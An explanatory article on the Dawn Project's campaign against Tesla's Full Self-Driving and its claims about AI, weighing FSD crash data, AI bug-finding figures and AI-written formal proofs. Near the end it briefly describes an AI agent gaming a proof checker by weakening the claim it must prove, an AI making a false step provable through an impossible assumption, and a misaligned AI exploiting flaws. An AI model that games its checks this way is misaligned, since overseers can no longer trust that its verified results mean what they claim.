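In August 2022 the Dawn Project released a video of a Tesla hitting child-sized mannequins on a test track. Electrek (2022) objected that the driver had never properly activated FSD, and the group produced a sworn statement that he had, Fortune reported. In a cease-and-desist letter, a Tesla lawyer called the tests "seriously deceptive and likely fraudulent", according to TechCrunch. The Dawn Project ran more mannequin tests that October in Goleta, California. It later announced that FSD had run a stop sign while being supervised by Ross Gerber, a Tesla investor who was trying to prove the group wrong. It showed FSD's failures in Super Bowl advertisements in 2023 and 2024, and the second drew a federal complaint over its use of a crash investigator's logo (Electrek, *The Dawn Project got in trouble with the feds*, 2024). A short advertisement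 can't show how many attempts it took to film each failure. The group's June 2025 test in Austin was more informative, because FSD drove past a stopped school bus and hit a mannequin in all eight runs, InsideEVs reported.

### How FSD stands in late 2026

In February 2023, under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled every car with FSD, more than 360,000 of them, according to Fortune (2023). O'Dowd responded, "Achieved our goal", Hetzner (2023) reported in *The tech CEO behind the Super Bowl ad warning against self-driving tech*. This overstated the result, because Tesla carried out the recall with an over-the-air update and FSD stayed on the roads he wanted it removed from.

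NHTSA has since opened two larger investigations, both apparently still open. One, into traffic violations, covers about 2.9 million cars. It began with 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In most of them, FSD ran a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

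The other investigation concerns glare, fog and dust. NHTSA suspects that FSD sometimes fails to detect that its cameras can't see properly, and so doesn't warn the driver in time. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles, with nine crashes and one death (NHTSA, 2026). According to Electrek, this has historically been the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall, and it usually takes up to 18 months. NHTSA was still gathering evidence in July. It wrote in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they needed to intervene.

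Tesla has started to remove the driver. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of the car's safety certification the same day (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October the agency began reviewing a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Tesla can no longer answer criticism of these cars by pointing to a human driver.

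Tesla's earlier robotaxi pilot gives a rough idea of how far the software has come. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles. That is four to eight times the human crash rate, depending on the benchmark, but the distance between crashes is about three times the 18,000 miles implied by the Dawn Project's 2022 demand. However, Tesla had safety monitors in some cars and others working remotely, and nobody outside the company knows how many crashes they prevented.

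Accounts from people who worked on FSD support some of O'Dowd's specific complaints. Carrier Management (2026) published interviews with a former Tesla engineer and nine former Tesla data labelers, who review driving footage. They said that in recent months the software still struggled to stop for school buses and avoid emergency vehicles.

Tesla says that FSD is much safer than human drivers, and its finance chief has claimed "10x safer". A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) explains why that figure is unreliable. Tesla counted only its own crashes in which an airbag went off, but compared them with a national figure for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are milder. It compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older. It also counted a crash against FSD only if the software was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's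 reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The letter adds that NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, so the agency's crash data can't show whether FSD is safer either. In July the agency asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which could allow a proper comparison.

### What the count of 60 deaths includes

O'Dowd said in August 2026 that Tesla's software had "killed 60 people", and compared this with 27 deaths from the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could explode. The count was 50 when the Santa Barbara Independent rode with him in 2025. By April 2026, The Dawn Project (2026) counted 59 deaths and 3,069 crashes since 2021, citing NHTSA data.

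Those data cover more than FSD. Carmakers must report serious crashes in which any driver-assistance system of this class was on within 30 seconds of the impact. For Tesla, that includes Autopilot, the simpler system that mainly keeps a car in its lane on highways. The Dawn Project's count refers to "Tesla's self-driving technology", and an earlier press release (The Dawn Project, 2024) used almost the same label for Autopilot and FSD together. The 60 deaths therefore almost certainly include some in cars running only Autopilot.

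Outsiders can't easily tell Autopilot crashes from Full Self-Driving crashes, because Tesla withholds the software version and the crash description from nearly all its public reports. Electrek's Fred Lambert has been matching the reports to local news by place, time and type of car (*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, 2026). One match is a crash in Batavia, Illinois, in March 2026, when a Model Y turned left across the path of a pickup truck and a passenger in the Tesla died. Tesla's filing confirms that driver assistance was on, but doesn't go as far as Lambert's headline, *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (2026). His inference that it was Full Self-Driving is still a good one, since basic Autopilot can't turn left at a junction. In Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Model 3 with driver assistance on ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old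 man, but *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) doesn't identify which system was on.

*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla filed 236 crash reports for July 2026, its highest monthly total, including four fatal crashes that killed seven people. Three more fatal crashes came to light in November (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). Part of the rise may reflect more driving with the systems on.

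A report that a system was on also doesn't mean that it caused the crash. In June 2026, a Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. NHTSA opened a special investigation, one of nearly 50 since 2016 into Teslas with driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Federal crash investigators then found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Such a crash can still enter the data, because the rule requires only that the system was on at some point in the last 30 seconds before the crash.

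So the data don't support the claim "killed 60 people." FSD probably caused well under 60 deaths, though some crashes may be missing from the data because the impact destroyed the car's transmitter. The low-visibility investigation, which concerns FSD alone, lists one death, but it covers only one type of failure.

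## What does the Dawn Project say about artificial intelligence?

The Dawn Project treats artificial intelligence as another kind of unreliable software. O'Dowd objects to chatbots for much the same reasons he objects to FSD, which is also an AI product. He thinks both do far less than their makers promise, and that nobody should rely on them where a mistake could kill someone.

### The 2024 advertisements

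In 2024 the group bought full-page advertisements about AI in the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times. According to Argophilia, O'Dowd used them to ask whether the industry was "The Magnificent Scam by the Magnificent Seven", a reference to investors' nickname for Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. The exact dates are unclear, but the ads probably ran in the second half of the year, because Argophilia's report describes a Toys "R" Us commercial from June 2024 as being from "earlier this year".

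The group portrayed Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as sellers of snake oil, according to Computer Weekly's *Dawn Project calls out Big Tech for selling AI snake oil*. In its main example, someone asked ChatGPT, in which Microsoft had invested $13 billion, for US states ending in the letter Y, and three of the five answers were wrong. O'Dowd also said that hallucinations, the false statements chatbots make with apparent confidence, were a "fundamental and unsolvable" weakness, and that researchers couldn't explain some of AI's bad decisions. On its website, the group compared AI companies seeking vast sums for bigger models to a gambler who insists his system is sound.

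The spelling error is plausible. Only Kentucky and New Jersey end in Y, so any list of five states with that ending contains at least three mistakes. Language models were prone to this kind of error because they process text in chunks of several letters rather than individual letters. Leading models can now spell out each name before answering, and should rarely fail such a question.

The group was less precise about another figure. It wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted $7 trillion from investors "to build a super AI", in a passage quoted in flyingpenguin's *Dawn Project Calls Out Big Tech for AI Snake Oil*. Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, reported that Altman wanted up to $7 trillion for a chip project.

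O'Dowd argued more broadly in *The 'Magnificent Seven' are Pouring Billions into Useless AI*, an opinion article in International Policy Digest, that AI is useless for anything beyond trivialities. He cited the companies' own usage rules. OpenAI barred ChatGPT from high-stakes automated decisions, Google barred Gemini from air traffic control and nuclear facilities, and Meta barred Llama from heavy machinery and critical infrastructure. O'Dowd took these rules as an admission that the products don't work. But they only show that the companies wouldn't vouch for their models in those roles, where O'Dowd himself doesn't want AI used.

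A product can be useful even if it is unfit to run a reactor. The hosts of the TWiT podcast cited press reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI took in $6.7 billion. Those figures are revenue, not profit, and investors may still be paying too much for AI companies. But to show a scam, O'Dowd would need evidence that executives knew their products had no real use, and the small print isn't evidence of that.

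The gambler comparison has held up worst, because newer models are much better. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995. Even O'Dowd's figures for FSD show progress. In 2022 the group estimated one likely collision every 36 minutes, or about every 18 miles at 30 miles per hour. In his 2024 article, O'Dowd wrote that drivers had to prevent a crash every 134 miles. Other complaints have held up better. Models still hallucinate, and O'Dowd said in August 2026 that a new FSD release his group had tested days earlier still drove past a stopped school bus.

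### How many flaws have AI tools found?

That August, the podcast hosts asked how AI had changed programming and the threat from hackers. O'Dowd brought up Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find security flaws by itself. He said it only finds flaws that are already there. By his account, humans had reported 48,000 vulnerabilities to the US National Vulnerability Database in the past year, and Mythos "20 or 30 or 50 or something like that". He said AI would be important if it could find 98% of the bugs, or maybe even 50%, but it was finding a fraction of a percent.

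His count was much too low. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives Anthropic's totals for May, three months before the interview. Anthropic (2026) is a public dashboard with newer totals, which also include bugs found by other Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
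| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Evidence from software makers supports the same conclusion. Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos. That is more than five times O'Dowd's highest figure for everything Mythos had submitted.

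O'Dowd's "fraction of a percent" is correct on one measure. The National Vulnerability Database lists flaws that have a CVE number, the standard public identifier. By November, 230 of the flaws Anthropic found had received one, about 0.5% of O'Dowd's total of 48,000 for human researchers. But flaws often get a CVE number late in a slow process, and some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. Maintainers had received reports of 5,087 flaws from Anthropic, about 11% of that total. Some of those will be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without the outside check.

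The true number could be far higher. If 94% of all the candidates were real, as in the reviewed group, Claude would have found nearly 36,000 flaws in a year. That is a rough upper estimate, because Anthropic prioritizes the more serious candidates and a smaller share of the rest may be real. Other people had already reported some of the confirmed flaws.

None of these ratios measures the share of all bugs that AI can find, which was O'Dowd's question, because nobody knows how many flaws a large program still contains. The Firefox result is a reason for caution. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos as it had two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. The earlier search presumably missed most of those flaws, and a future model may show that Mythos also missed most of the flaws present.

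O'Dowd is right that these tools look for existing flaws, but so do human researchers, and a hacker needs only an existing flaw. Some of the published flaws are in the kind of software he worries about. One is a critical flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library, that let an attacker forge the certificates a device uses to check what it is connecting to. Another is a high-severity flaw in open62541, which industrial machines use to exchange data.

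### Can an erratic author write reliable code?

O'Dowd said his company doesn't use AI for programming because it is "too erratic to depend on for this kind of coding", where the code has to be right every time. But he makes his programmers defend even a single risky command to a group of experienced reviewers. Engineers there don't have to trust whoever wrote the code, so AI's erratic output isn't a decisive reason to avoid it.

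Mathematical proof, the method behind the seL4 kernel, allows a much stricter check. A proof written for a computer is a long series of small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program called a proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the AI has to try again. Failed attempts waste time, but the checker is very unlikely to accept a false proof because it is a small program that is itself verified.

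Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far. Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The project started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see if any of them crashes it. The process went roughly as follows:

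1. The team turned each fuzz test into a precise claim that the program will finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
2. Claude tried to prove the claim for the compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs.
3. Where a bug made the claim false, Claude had to fix the bug first.
4. The proof checker accepted or rejected the result.

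No amount of testing could establish such a claim. An input of only 16 bytes already has more than 10³⁸ possible values.

The proofs cover 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). No team could review that many lines by hand, but a checker can verify them instead. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

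But the guarantee is narrow. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, so brake software could pass this test and still apply the brakes too late. The proofs don't cover code that the test programs never reach, or the same library compiled for a different type of processor. The test programs were also single-threaded (they did one thing at a time), so the proofs don't cover race conditions, which O'Dowd considers among the hardest bugs to catch.

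A proof can also be valid but prove the wrong claim. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, give an example in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). Researchers asked an AI to formalize the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI added a condition that x must be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. They also cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements passed the computer's basic checks, but only 60.5% matched the meaning of the original statements.

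Anthropic's project avoided much of this problem because it used existing tests, a simple property and the compiled code itself. More ambitious proofs will need people to decide exactly what the software should do. Wayne (2026), who teaches these methods, writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that the idea that they will solve AI programming once and for all is "nonsense".

O'Dowd's objection is therefore sound for AI-written code that nobody has checked properly, but too broad as a rule against using AI at all. The objection is much stronger when the AI runs inside the machine. Engineers can check AI-written code for months before installing it, but a neural network that steers a car makes new decisions many times a second, and nobody can write an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability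 Perspective* that testing alone can't provide enough assurance for systems that pose serious risks. The makers of such AI therefore have no adequate way to show that it is safe.

### Does faster bug-finding strengthen the case for replacing software?

O'Dowd gave AI bug-finders little credit, but their success supports part of his argument. As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them by November. The Next Web described the gap in May as "orders of magnitude". Finished patches must also be installed, which is especially slow on a power grid because operators can't easily reboot their equipment.

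Attackers can use similar tools in the meantime. Techzine reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks. Easier attacks make old, fragile software more dangerous, and O'Dowd makes a good case that operators can't make it safe by fixing one bug at a time.

Part of the backlog may reflect a shortage of people. Mozilla, which has paid security staff, fixed all 271 of its Firefox flaws, while many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers. More reviewers and programmers would reduce the backlog without replacing anything.

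The same progress in AI also weakens the case for O'Dowd's remedy, which is to have elite programmers write critical code by hand at thousands of dollars a line. He told the podcast that owners can either stop using weak software or fix it. Fixing it has become more practical now that Claude has repaired widely used code and proved properties of it. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, another company that sells verification, argues for proving that flaws are absent instead of racing to patch them. That goal is close to O'Dowd's, and AI could make it affordable for far more software than his programmers could rewrite.

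### Unreliable software and misaligned AI

O'Dowd worries about software that fails or gets hacked. Many AI researchers have a different worry, that a capable AI may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A misaligned AI could do harm without an ordinary bug or an intruder, because it would be working competently toward the wrong goal.

O'Dowd doesn't seem to have taken a public position on artificial intelligence. The nearest thing is a line on the Dawn Project's website, quoted by Computer Weekly, in which the group mocks the sales talk of AI promoters who say their technology will bring paradise, "or maybe it will exterminate everyone". In Jacobsen's interview *Dan O'Dowd on Elon Musk's Empire of Broken Promises*, he dismisses Musk's company xAI because it "can't even spell Pennsylvania correctly". Mihalascu reported that the group called computers a "grave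 threat to humanity" in 2022, but its reason was that people had connected both computers and safety-critical devices to the internet.

More secure infrastructure would give some protection against a misaligned AI by leaving it fewer flaws to exploit. This security would help much less if the operator had already put the AI in charge, just as flawless code doesn't stop an intruder with a stolen login. Proof checking has a similar weakness. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the claim it has to prove instead of finding the bug. The checker would accept the weaker claim because its proof would be valid.
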